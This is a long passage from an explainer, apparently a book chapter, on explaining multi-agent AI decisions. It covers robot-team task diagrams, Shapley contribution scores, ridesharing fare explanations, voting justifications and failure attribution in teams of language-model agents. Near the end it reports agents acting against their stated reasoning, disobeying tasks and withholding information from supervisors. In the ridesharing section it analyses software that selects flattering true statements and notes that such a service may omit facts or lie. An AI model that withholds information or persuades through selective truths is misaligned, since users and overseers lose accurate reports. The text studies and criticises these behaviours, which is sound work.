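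The software also answers questions about when robots do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. A filter removes facts irrelevant to the question. Without it, the answer to "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?" included the fire and the obstacle, but not that a ground robot has to help. In a study with 116 participants, people answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones.

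*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that these answers describe likely paths, not one particular run. It still rates them as reliable, on the grounds that they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour. That rating seems generous, because the software observes what the team does without examining the policy's inner workings. Its answers can therefore correctly describe how the robots tend to behave without revealing what made the network choose an action.

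A follow-up, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023), deals with the order of tasks. In one example, the robots fight the fire, remove the obstacle and then rescue the victim. A user asks why they don't remove the obstacle first and then have robot 1 rescue the victim alone. The software searches the whole map for a path that fits this plan. If it finds none, it runs the team again to look for missed behaviour. It then explains the first step that fails, corrects it and checks the plan again, until the plan works. In this example, it explains that the fire has to be out before the robots can remove the obstacle, and that robot 1 needs robot 3's help to rescue the victim.

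With these explanations, 88 participants correctly judged an average of 3.1 of 4 new plans, compared with 0.6 when they used a method adapted from single robots. But the adapted method explained only the first failure, and half of the plans had several, so participants often lacked information they needed. The word "cannot" in the explanations is also too strong, because the software only found no run in its samples where the event happened.

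### Combining separate records into one diagram

A decentralised team has no joint policy to map, and its robots may have no common clock. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore start from each robot's own record of a mission. Suppose robot 1 removes an obstacle (task A) and then joins robot 2 in rescuing a victim (task C), while robot 3 fights a fire elsewhere (task B). The software combines their records as follows:

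1. It works out which tasks each robot completed from the robot's rewards and changes of state. This gives the sequences "A, C" for robot 1, "C" for robot 2 and "B" for robot 3.
2. It draws a starting point and adds robot 1's tasks, with an arrow from the start to A and another from A to C.
3. C is already in the diagram when it reaches robot 2, so it adds robot 2's name to C. It also draws an arrow from the start to C, because C is robot 2's first task.
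4. It adds B for robot 3, with an arrow from the start.
5. It deletes every arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary. The arrow from the start to C disappears, because the route through A already shows that C comes after the start.

The finished diagram has two branches:

- start → A (robot 1) → C (robots 1 and 2)
- start → B (robot 3)

This is a *Hasse diagram*, a standard way of drawing a partial order, in which the sequence of only some items is known. It shows that A came before C and that two robots cooperated on C. It doesn't show whether robot 3 fought the fire before, during or after the other tasks, because nothing in the records connects its work to those tasks.

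Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram never contradicts the order in which a robot did its own tasks, and that each robot's full sequence appears along some path. The proof assumes that the records are accurate and complete, so if robot 2's record were lost, the diagram would show robot 1 rescuing the victim alone. The method also assumes that robots finish a joint task at the same moment. It seems to require that each task happen only once, because a robot that patrolled A, then C, then A again would create a loop. It therefore suits rescue missions better than patrols.

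A Hasse diagram can describe what happened in one particular mission, unlike the most probable path of a centralised team. An operator could use it afterwards to find out which robots worked together.

### Answering "when", "why not" and "what"

The software answers questions by comparing diagrams from many simulated missions, because one mission can't show what a task normally requires. To keep the example short, suppose the software has only the diagram above, and someone asks when robots 1 and 2 do C.

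The software finds C in the diagram and follows the arrows in both directions. This leads to A but not B, so the diagram doesn't show whether B came before C. The software therefore adds "B is complete" to an *uncertainty dictionary*, which lists the facts whose timing relative to C is unknown.

Next, the software describes each point in the diagram by a row of true-or-false facts. For C, the row contains "A is complete", "B is complete", "robot 1 did C" and "robot 2 did C", all marked true. The software marks "B is complete" as true despite the uncertainty, because leaving it out could hide a real requirement.

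It then applies the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a method for simplifying logical formulas, to find the shortest combination of facts that separates C from the other points. The algorithm drops a fact when two successful cases differ only in that fact. If the robots had rescued the victim in another mission without removing the obstacle, for example, A would disappear from the formula. With one mission there is nothing to drop, so the formula is:

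A is complete AND B is complete AND robot 1 did C AND robot 2 did C

Finally, a template turns the formula into a sentence, with "must" for certain facts and "may" for those in the uncertainty dictionary.

For a "why not" question, the software looks for the facts that distinguish the situation the user describes from the successful cases. For a "what" question, it lists the tasks that come directly after the given task as certain, and those with no known order as possible. The table shows the answers for the example.

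| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 do C? | Both must take part in C, and A must be complete. B may also need to be complete. |
| Why don't they do C when only B is complete? | A must be complete. |
| Why don't they do C when only A is complete? | B may need to be complete. |
| What happens after A? | The robots complete C. They may also complete B. |

Part of the first answer is circular, since robots 1 and 2 have to take part in C to do it together. The example in the paper has the same flaw. The useful information is that A comes first.

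When there are many missions, the last answer is less certain than it sounds. The published algorithm treats a task as certain if it directly followed the given task in even one mission. In a test where robots had to collect nine items of food, the answer to a "what" question listed eight tasks as certain to come next.

The answers also depend on which facts the developers consider relevant. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the number of facts, so the developers have to choose a limited set in advance. If they leave out battery levels, for example, the answers can't refer to a flat battery.

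### How compact the explanations are

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which robots move around a grid and observe only nearby squares. They compared it with single-robot methods applied to each robot separately. The table gives the results for the largest version of each task, based on 100 missions.

| Task (robots, tasks) | Points in the diagram | Points in the comparison summary | "Must" and "may" conditions in a "when" answer | Conditions in the comparison answer |
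|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | 8 | 534 | 9 and 2 | 54 |
| Foraging (9, 9) | 10 | 723 | 13 and 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse (4, 19) | 20 | 1,274 | 0 and 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates (7, 6) | 7 | 265 | 8 and 3 | 20 |

The software produced every summary and answer in under a second. The robots in the table had shared information during training. Robots that trained separately gave similar results, but the researchers used smaller versions of the foraging and warehouse tasks because training did not succeed in the larger ones.

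The difference between 8 and 534 points is less impressive than it looks, because the diagram describes one mission, whereas the comparison summary covers every sequence that nine robots followed in 100 missions. A diagram for seven tasks has eight points because it contains each task once, plus the start. A hundred such diagrams would have 800 points, more than the comparison summary.

The diagram is compact because it shows only one mission, which is enough for someone asking about that mission. It is less useful as a summary of how the team usually behaves. The paper suggests showing the most frequent diagram, but in search and rescue all 100 missions produced different ones, so any diagram would represent only one mission in a hundred. The 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows, but this is weak evidence that the missions were similar, since two diagrams with the same number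 of arrows can show different robots doing the tasks in a different order.

The comparison is fairer for "when" answers because both methods used all 100 missions. Two "may" conditions and nine "must" conditions are much easier to read than 54 conditions, even if some are circular.

### What "must" and "may" leave open

The word "must" suggests that C depends on A, but the diagrams only show that A came first. The obstacle may have blocked the way to the victim, or robot 1 may have removed it only because it was on the robot's usual route, in which case the rescue could have gone ahead with the obstacle still there. The diagrams would be identical in both cases. If the rescue didn't depend on A, an operator who read that A must be complete might delay it needlessly by sending a robot to the obstacle first. The method doesn't test for this dependence, but a developer could do so by stopping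 robot 1 from removing the obstacle in a simulation and seeing whether the rescue still happens.

"May" combines two doubts, about whether B came before C and whether C needs B. Synchronised clocks would settle only the first, which would remove many of the "may" conditions.

In the warehouse, all 153 conditions were uncertain. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots working very independently of each other in time. The diagrams had 20 points and 19 arrows, as one would expect if the robots never shared a task. Without joint tasks to connect the robots' records, the software can't establish the order of different robots' deliveries. An operator could do little with a list of 153 conditions that may be necessary. The method therefore works best for teams whose robots often work on tasks together.

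It also needs a sequence of tasks as input. For the ten drones that chose the worse search area, the diagram might show only "search east" with ten names beside it. It would leave out the messages that led the fleet to choose east, because reading a message isn't a task.

### Could people use the answers?

In the first of two user studies, 20 people recruited through university mailing lists used both kinds of summary. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 answers right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the comparison summaries. They rated the new summaries as more complete, but not significantly better on the other six measures, which included understanding and trust.

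The participants saw a table of robots and tasks and a list of rules about task order, which the researchers had derived from Hasse diagrams. They didn't see the diagrams. The screen showed the three most frequent plans and how often each occurred. The study therefore supports presenting the information this way, but doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams.

The second study, with 21 participants, tested the answers to questions in a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Participants made more correct predictions with the new answers for all three types of question, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". These figures are the average improvement divided by how much it varied between participants, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven measures and didn't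 take longer to respond.

The design of the questions probably accounts for part of these large effects. Some questions offered "maybe" as a possible reply, but only the new answers included uncertain conditions, so participants who had the comparison answers could hardly know when "maybe" was right. Testing the new answers against ones that gave the same conditions without separating "must" from "may" would show how much the distinction helps.

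Both studies measured whether people understood the text about the robots, so an operator who believed a false "must" statement in it would have scored well. Neither study tested whether the text was true or whether it helped anyone run a mission.

### Scoring each robot's contribution

Other researchers ask how much each robot contributed to the team's result. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*, the formula from game theory behind SHAP, with robots in place of input features. Suppose robot 1 would deliver 4 packages alone, robot 2 would deliver 2 alone, and together they deliver 10. Robot 1 adds 4 packages if it starts the team and 8 if it joins robot 2. Robot 2 adds 2 if it starts and 6 if it joins. The Shapley value is the average of what a robot adds over both orders:

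Robot 1: ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 2) = 6

Robot 2: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 4) = 4

For larger teams, the average covers every order in which the robots could join. The scores always add up to the team's result, and a robot that never changes that result scores zero.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, applied this to six simulated agents that harvest apples. Five had similar scores, and the sixth, which wandered around without picking anything, scored close to zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's total reward stayed at about 450. A developer could use this result to build a smaller team that performs equally well.

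As an earlier section explained, exact Shapley values quickly take too long to calculate as teams grow, so Heuillet and colleagues estimated them from random samples of possible teams. In a simpler test, with three agents chasing a fourth, the estimates differed from the exact values by about 5 per cent on average. Even with sampling, the calculation for five harvesters took about ten hours on a desktop processor, using 1,000 samples per agent.

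The scores also depend on whether the simulation makes an absent agent stand still, act at random or copy a teammate's actions. In the harvest task, scores differed by 73 reward units on average between standing still and copying a teammate. If five harvesters share a reward of 450 equally, each accounts for 90, so this choice can matter almost as much as an agent's whole contribution. The researchers preferred standing still, because a stand-in that keeps moving can damage the harvest and lower the scores.

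*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs less computation. It adapts *difference rewards*, which compare the team's result with and without one agent, so the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the team. Its scores correlated strongly with Shapley values. In the package example, a plain difference would score robot 1 at 8 and robot 2 at 6. This ranks them correctly, but the scores add up to 14, although the robots delivered only 10 packages.

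All these scores are averages over many runs, and Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values can't explain a single run or action. The scores also hide cooperation, so a reader can't tell from Robot 1's score of 6 that 4 of the 10 packages depended on the robots working together. A Hasse diagram would list both robots beside any task they shared, but it wouldn't show how much each one contributed.

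Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, score how important each agent is at each moment. Their software learns to replace as many agents' actions as possible with random ones while keeping the team's reward almost the same, and the agents whose actions it leaves unchanged count as important. In a simulated football attack, the software first picked out the player running with the ball, then the one who received it and passed it on, and finally the scorer.

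The researchers randomised the actions of the agent that each method rated most important. Randomising the agents chosen by their own method changed the team's reward most in all seven tasks, which is good evidence that the method finds agents that matter. In a survey of 36 people, 75 per cent found its choices closer to their intuition than those of other methods, and 58 per cent found it helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy. Agreement with intuition is weaker evidence, because people may expect the player with the ball to be the important one even when it isn't.

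### Asking what would have changed

To find out whether an event caused a result, one can ask what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a single action in a completed run. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The software estimates an 82 per cent chance that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

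The software then attributes about 46 per cent of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the other 54 per cent to how the patient's condition would have changed. It uses Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. For the rescue robots, the same kind of analysis could estimate whether leaving the obstacle in place would have prevented the rescue and, if so, whether this was because the obstacle would have blocked the way or because robot 2 would have gone elsewhere.

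Such an answer requires a model of how each action and each chance event affects what follows. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models can fit the same observations but lead to different conclusions about what would have happened. To choose a model, they assume, among other things, that the unobserved chance events are independent. This assumption could fail if one gust of wind affected several drones at once.

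When a team fails, the order in which agents show faults is a poor guide to the cause. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a failing team to dominoes, where the first may fall slowly and a later one dramatically. An agent that is sensitive to small disturbances can therefore show a fault before the agent that caused it.

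One software tool flags the first agent whose policy becomes unstable, meaning small changes in what the agent observes could greatly change what it does. The tool then works backwards to check whether another agent's actions were amplifying the problem. In simulations, it identified the true source in 88.2 to 99.4 per cent of cases. It assumes that each failure starts with one agent, and it needs access to the agents' neural networks, so an investigator would need the developer's cooperation.

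A fault doesn't have to start with any one agent, however. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that looks for situations in which the agents fail to coordinate their decisions. This could help a developer whose robots each work well alone but get in each other's way at a doorway.

### From a simple reward to a herd

The methods described so far explain what a trained team does, but not why training produced that behaviour. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* describes simulated prey that learned to herd. They lost a point when a predator touched them and received a small penalty for using energy, but nobody rewarded them for staying together. Reward decomposition, which separates one learner's goals, would therefore not explain the herd.

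To trace the herd to individual decisions, the researchers place a virtual prey at every position in the simulated area. The real agents can't detect it, so it doesn't disturb them. The software maps the policy's responses by calculating what the virtual prey would observe at each position and how the trained policy would make it turn.

The map showed a sharp line, with prey on either side of it turning in opposite directions. This line matched the boundary between the predators' zones, if each zone contains all the points closest to one predator. Scattered prey moved to the boundary and then travelled along it, and when the predators moved, the prey followed the boundary to its new position. The prey end up together because they all head for this boundary.

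The researchers also retrained the prey without certain information. The prey still formed a group without knowing which way their neighbours were facing, but not without relative positions. Retraining is better evidence than a ranking of input features. In this study, for example, SHAP gave different scores to the predator's position along the two axes of the map, although the simulated world was the same in every direction.

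The reason the reward leads to this behaviour is less certain. Moving to the boundary between two predators' zones plausibly keeps prey away from both, but the experiments show only where trained prey go, not how they learned to go there. Researchers could test this explanation by making one predator harmless, retraining the prey and checking whether they still use its boundary.

The same kind of map worked for a cooperative task, in which simulated robots had to fill a shape such as a star. It showed that the policy's estimate of future reward was highest in the empty centre at first, and that the peak moved towards the edge as the centre filled. A developer could use the map to check whether robots are heading for the right places before deployment. An operator would need a much simpler version. The researchers didn't test the maps on users.

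## Shared rides and other decisions that favour some people over others

Someone who supervises a robot team usually wants the team to succeed, whereas a passenger in a shared taxi may have lost out when the system weighed her wishes against those of other passengers.

In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field for such cases, called *explainable decisions in multi-agent environments* (xMASE). They argue that explainable AI mostly deals with systems whose aim everyone accepts, such as classifying images correctly. When a system balances several people's preferences, a person affected by the result may not know what the system was optimising, and publishing the algorithm wouldn't tell her, because the aim depends partly on what the others wanted. An explanation therefore has to cover the others' preferences while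 protecting their privacy, and address whether the result is fair and whether she has reason to envy someone.

One example is a school timetable. Alice and Bob share a classroom, and each has to teach for four hours. Both would like to start at ten. Alice can start at eight but can't teach after two, while Bob can teach from nine until four. The software gives Alice eight to twelve and Bob twelve to four. Telling Bob the true reason he has to stay until four, that Alice can't teach after two, reveals something about Alice's life. She might not mind if they are friends, but she might if they are new colleagues.

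### Three passengers share a taxi

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo leave a station in one taxi, which takes them home in that order. The drive takes 8 minutes from Ana's home to Ben's, 8 from Ben's to Cleo's and 14 from Ana's to Cleo's. The shared ride costs $30 in total. The service divides this with a rule that Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021), in *Explaining Ridesharing*, used in their experiments:

fare = private fare × (cost of the shared ride ÷ sum of the private fares)

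The private fares add up to $50, so everyone pays 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent, of what a private taxi would have cost.

| Passenger | Time alone | Time shared | Detour | Private fare | Shared fare | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 min | 10 min | 0 min | $12 | $7.20 | $4.80 |
| Ben | 15 min | 18 min | 3 min | $18 | $10.80 | $7.20 |
| Cleo | 16 min | 26 min | 10 min | $20 | $12.00 | $8.00 |

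Cleo asks why the taxi didn't take her home first. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to answer such questions. The software adds the person's wish to the problem as a fixed requirement, solves the problem again and compares the two solutions. If the taxi has to take Cleo home first, the best route continues to Ben and then Ana. Cleo would arrive 10 minutes earlier, but Ben 6 minutes later and Ana 22 minutes later.

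The service could truthfully tell Cleo any of the following:

- She saved $8, more than anyone else in the taxi.
- Everyone paid 40 per cent less than for a private taxi.
- Taking her home first would have saved her 10 minutes and cost the other two 28 minutes in total.
- Her detour was 10 minutes, while the other two had detours of 3 minutes between them.

Only the third statement answers Cleo's question. The first two make the ride look good, and the fourth gives her grounds to ask for a lower fare. Ana got the same discount without losing any time, so Cleo has reason to envy Ana's terms. This fare rule doesn't compensate people for detours, so whether the fares are fair depends on whether a fair rule has to.

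Even a fare can reveal private information. Ana gets out first, so she doesn't see where Cleo lives. But she can work out from her own fare that everyone pays 60 per cent of their private fare. If the service told her that Cleo paid $12, she could calculate Cleo's private fare and estimate how far Cleo lives from the station. A combined figure, such as the 28 minutes, reveals less than separate figures for each passenger. Privacy is already a weak point of these services. *Ride Sharing & Data Privacy*, by Hesselmann, Gertheiss and Müller, notes that participants receive personal information about each other, such as names and ages, and that providers say little about how private that information is.

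### Choosing statements that please the passenger

Zar and colleagues wanted passengers to be more satisfied with shared rides so that they would share rides more often. Their software, AXIS, compares a ride with the alternatives and selects the comparisons most likely to please the passenger.

Sixteen of the candidate statements came from combining four choices: a private taxi or public transport, time or cost, an absolute difference or a percentage, and the shared ride or the alternative as the starting point. One example is "a private taxi would have cost 50% more than a shared ride". Another statement, about carbon dioxide emissions, was added to these. The rides came from real New York taxi requests. A program took groups of 12 people leaving the same station and divided them among taxis so that the total distance was as short as possible.

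They then ran four experiments on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, with 953 participants from the United States.

| Experiment | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 343 | Choose from 17 statements those that would please a customer |
| 2 | 180 | Do the same with the 6 statements kept after experiment 1 |
| 3 | 156 | Rate rides described with AXIS's statements or with all the facts |
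| 4 | 274 | Rate rides described with AXIS's statements or with random ones |

In the first experiment, people tended to compare the cost of a shared ride with a private taxi and its time with public transport, the comparisons that make a shared ride look best. They also preferred wording with larger percentages. If a shared ride is 20 per cent cheaper than a taxi, for example, they preferred to say that the taxi costs 25 per cent more.

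The researchers trained a small neural network on data from the second experiment. Its inputs were the ride's cost and duration, how these differed from the alternatives, and the emissions saved. The network was right about 75 per cent of the time when predicting whether people would choose a given statement.

In the last two experiments, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. They were significantly more satisfied with AXIS's statements than with all the facts or a random selection. The random selection contained about as many statements as AXIS's (2.5 on average), so the number of statements doesn't explain the difference in satisfaction between those two.

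The participants only imagined the rides, and no group rated a ride without added information, so we can't tell how much AXIS improves on saying nothing. In the third experiment, the full facts were plain prices and times, while AXIS presented comparisons, so the wording may have mattered as much as the selection of facts. The network also learned what people think will please a customer. Kraus and colleagues had warned that a model of which explanations people like differs from a model of which ones raise their satisfaction, though the last two experiments suggest the first can serve as a rough substitute for the second.

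By Beyer and colleagues' definition, AXIS doesn't explain the decision. "A private taxi would have cost more" gives no reason for putting Cleo in a taxi with Ana and Ben. Zar and colleagues acknowledge that their statements don't explain the system's output.

### True statements that mislead

In one of the test rides, a passenger paid $7.53 for a 13-minute shared journey. A private taxi would have cost $13.83 and taken 12 minutes, and public transport would have cost $2.50 and taken 26 minutes. AXIS selected three statements: the shared ride saved $6.30 over a private taxi, a private taxi would have cost 83 per cent more, and the shared ride saved 4 minutes over public transport. The 4 minutes must be a mistake, since the times differ by 13. Even with that corrected, the passenger wouldn't learn that public transport costs a third as much as the shared ride, which is probably the fact she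 most needs if she is deciding how to travel next time.

The same paper contains a mathematical argument that makes the omission look worse. Suppose a private taxi costs $8, $10, $12 or $14, each equally likely, and the service can disclose the fare or stay silent but can't lie. It wants the passenger to believe that the taxi is expensive. If she hears nothing, she might guess the average, $11, so the service would disclose fares of $12 and $14. But then silence means $8 or $10, and her best guess falls to $9, so the service would disclose $10 too. That leaves only $8 for silence. A service facing rational passengers therefore has to disclose every fare except possibly the lowest, which they will guess anyway.

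A passenger who reasoned like this would take AXIS's omission of the bus fare as a sign that the bus is cheap. Some of AXIS's success may therefore depend on passengers not noticing such omissions. The argument also requires that the service can't gain by lying. In a follow-up, *Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* (2023), the same researchers found that if lying only carries a penalty, the service may sometimes withhold information or even lie.

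Defenders of this approach can reply that every explanation omits something. Cleo doesn't need a list of all six possible routes, and if two true answers are equally informative, the service may as well give the one she prefers. People also don't accept just any answer. Zehtabi and colleagues showed 207 computer science students results that were deliberately bad for them, and asked how satisfied they were and how much they wanted to complain, both before and after an explanation. One group received only the apology "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 5, for a problem in which people share limited storage space.

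| Explanation | Satisfaction | Desire to complain |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| Apology | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| How much the group would lose overall | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| Who would gain and lose what | 2.77 | 2.97 |

Real reasons worked significantly better than the apology in all four kinds of problem tested, so satisfaction depends partly on what an explanation contains. This supports the reply. But the study didn't test whether people would still complain about a result that was bad for the whole group. If a persuasive explanation reduced those complaints too, it would hide faults in the system. Researchers could check this by explaining both good and faulty allocations and comparing the complaints.

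The reply justifies using satisfaction to choose the wording or to choose between equally informative answers, but it doesn't justify hiding a fact that would change what the passenger does next or whether she thinks the result is fair. By that standard, the service can leave out the other routes but has to mention the bus fare. The service could also make passengers happier by giving them better rides. *Human Satisfaction as the Ultimate Goal in Ridesharing* (2018) presents software that assigns passengers to taxis using a learned model of what satisfies them.

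### Justifying a result by principles

A service could also justify a result by showing that it follows from principles people accept. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) presents software that does this for votes. The software searches for a set of principles that permits only the chosen result, then shows the reasoning step by step.

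Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, give an example in which five wine experts rank three wines:

- Two experts: Chianti, Brunello, Amarone
- One expert: Brunello, Amarone, Chianti
- One expert: Brunello, Chianti, Amarone
- One expert: Amarone, Chianti, Brunello

Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two. If we accept the principle that a wine which beats every other wine in a direct comparison should win alone, Chianti is the winner.

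Other principles lead to a tie between Chianti and Brunello. The experts can be split into two groups. The first contains one expert who ranks the wines Chianti, Brunello, Amarone and the one who ranks them Brunello, Chianti, Amarone. Both prefer Brunello to Amarone, so Amarone shouldn't win, and swapping Chianti and Brunello leaves the group's set of rankings unchanged, so those two should tie. The other three experts' rankings form a cycle, with each wine first once, second once and third once, so all three wines should tie. When two groups vote together, the winners should be the options that won in both, which here are Chianti and Brunello.

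Someone who has already seen the result could therefore choose whichever principles support it, much as AXIS chooses favourable comparisons. But Boixel and Endriss prove that one set of principles can't justify two different results for the same votes, provided at least one voting rule satisfies the whole set, so committing to the principles before the vote prevents this. The taxi service could do the same by publishing its fare rule in advance, because "everyone gets the same discount" supports Cleo's fare of $12, while "nobody should prefer another passenger's terms" counts against it.

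Selective justifications persuade people. *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested explanations of votes on three cereal brands with 465 participants. The software measures each brand in six ways, such as first-place votes and direct comparisons, and mentions only measures on which no other brand beats the winner. The explanations raised satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least preferred option. They also made participants less likely to think that another brand should have won. But in two of the six test votes, the winner led only in first-place votes and another brand led on the other five measures, so an explanation that mentioned only first-place votes would leave out the best argument against the result.

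Researchers know less about how people judge justifications based on stated principles, a question that *The Fairness Fair* (2023) describes as mainly unstudied. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) found that people most often see a division of goods as fair if nobody would prefer another person's share. Some of its other results depended on whether participants could see how much the others valued the goods, so withholding private information can change how fair a division seems.

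Principles also don't remove the privacy problem. The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) notes that the methods it reviewed for justifying voting results reveal all the ballots. This may be acceptable for anonymous votes in a large election, but five colleagues could probably guess who cast which vote.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) explains the results of elections that choose a whole committee. It treats voters as if they paid for the candidates they support, which gives a measure of each voter's influence. A similar account could show Cleo how much her wishes counted over many rides, though the paper doesn't cover taxis. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) looks at results based on comparing options in pairs.

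### When agents settle the allocation themselves

In all these examples, one program has everyone's preferences and computes the result. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that work out an allocation among themselves, such as software agents that schedule meetings for their users. Each combination of choices carries a numerical penalty, and the agents search for choices that keep the total low. No agent has a record of all the penalties.

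A user asks an agent why it made one choice rather than another. If the question involves other agents' choices, the agent requests the relevant costs from them and compares the totals. In the paper's example, the current choice costs 2 and the alternative would cost 5, of which 2 comes from one neighbouring agent and 3 from another. The agent can shorten the explanation by mentioning only the 3, since that already exceeds 2. As long as no cost is negative, the omitted cost can't make the alternative better. This omission is harmless, unlike AXIS's omission of the bus fare, because it hides nothing that favours the alternative.

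The method can't justify every result. Agents often stop at a solution that no single change would improve, although several changes together might. In tests with ten agents and such solutions, the researchers asked about the best available alternative. The method could always justify the current solution when the question concerned one choice, but only in 78 to 86 per cent of cases when it concerned three to nine. In the rest, the alternative was better for the group. Honesty would require telling the user this, and the agents could then adopt the better solution.

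The method worked with up to 50 agents, but it assumes that no messages get lost. In a study with 130 participants, 64 per cent found an explanation based on two people's preferences easier to understand than one based on three, and 81 per cent found it easier than one based on four. The study measured which explanations people preferred, not how much they understood. Participants in Zehtabi and colleagues' study tended to be more satisfied with detailed explanations, but the added detail there was about who would gain or lose. The longer explanations in the 130-person study mostly added further reasons for the same conclusion.

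Rachmut and colleagues' agents share a common goal, but agents that negotiate for different people may not. Suppose Ana's agent refused to share unless she got home first, and Cleo's agent agreed that she would be dropped off last because $8 was a large enough saving. The route would still be the shortest, but that wouldn't be why the agents chose it. To explain the choice truthfully, Cleo's agent would have to tell her that it accepted the detour in return for the saving. It therefore needs a record of the offers and of the instructions it followed.

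An agent may not be able to explain why the others refused its user a better deal. If Ana's agent revealed that she would have accepted a 5-minute detour, Cleo's agent could demand one next time. Agents therefore have a strategic reason, as well as a privacy reason, to keep their users' limits secret. A neutral mediator could receive the limits in confidence and suggest a compromise. In a 2023 talk with the same title as the xMASE paper, Kraus reported an experiment in which an automated mediator proposed agreements to 57 people, for example on where to put a bus stop. Explanations made them more likely to accept and less likely to make a counteroffer. But if people can't check the limits behind a proposal, they have to trust the mediator's explanation.

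Justification by principles carries over more easily, because anyone with the necessary data can check whether a negotiated result satisfies a principle. The three passengers got the same percentage discount, whether a central program or their own agents set the fares. But this shows only that the result fits the principle. If the agents never considered equal discounts, citing equal discounts as the reason would be unsound and wouldn't satisfy a legal right to learn the principles actually applied.

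## Teams of language-model agents explained after the event

To explain a deal afterwards, agents that negotiate for people need a record of their offers. Agents built on language models produce much of this record as they work, because they coordinate by writing to each other in ordinary language.

In a team of language-model agents, each agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next action. Its developer gives it a role, written instructions and tools such as a web browser. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which exactly one agent acts at each step. One such team, Magentic-One, has five agents, including an orchestrator that assigns the work, one that operates a web browser and one that reads local files. A team with an orchestrator is less self-organising than the ten drones, but its answers still come from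 an exchange of messages rather than from any one agent.

Suppose a family asks such a team what a ferry trip will cost for two adults and a child. The log might contain five steps:

1. The orchestrator asks the web agent for the fares.
2. The web agent reports last year's fares.
3. The orchestrator asks a calculating agent for the total.
4. The calculating agent charges the child the adult fare.
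5. A checking agent approves the total.

Anyone can read these messages, but they don't explain why the price is wrong. Step 2 doesn't show that the fares are out of date, so a reader has to check the ferry company's website. She also has to work out whether the agent could have found the current fares there, and which of the mistakes mattered. Three experts did this kind of work for Zhang and colleagues on 184 failed runs, some up to 130 steps long. It took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

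### What tends to go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) lists 14 kinds of failure, derived from a close analysis of 150 transcripts of runs. Cemri and Pan then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642. The transcripts came from seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
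| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), withholding information |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking a result badly or not at all |

In one of the taxonomy's examples, a phone agent has information about the username that a login requires but doesn't pass it on to the agent supervising it. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the login keeps failing. The taxonomy classifies this as withheld information. One could equally blame the supervisor for not asking, or the developer for not requiring the phone agent to report such information.

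The taxonomy gives developers a global explanation of how these teams fail. It is less useful for explaining a single run, because a label such as "repeated a step" describes a symptom. The agent may have repeated the step because its instructions were unclear or because it lost track of the conversation. Cemri and Pan acknowledge that root causes are hard to isolate. The size of the first category is also a reason to look beyond the individual agents for a cause, since an agent that carries on after finishing its task may never have been told clearly when to stop.

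### Which agent, and which step?

Zhang and colleagues set a narrower task, which they call *failure attribution*. Given the log of a failed run, software has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made its decisive error. They define this error with a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run after someone has corrected the mistake that agent i made at step t. The mistake is decisive if

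Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

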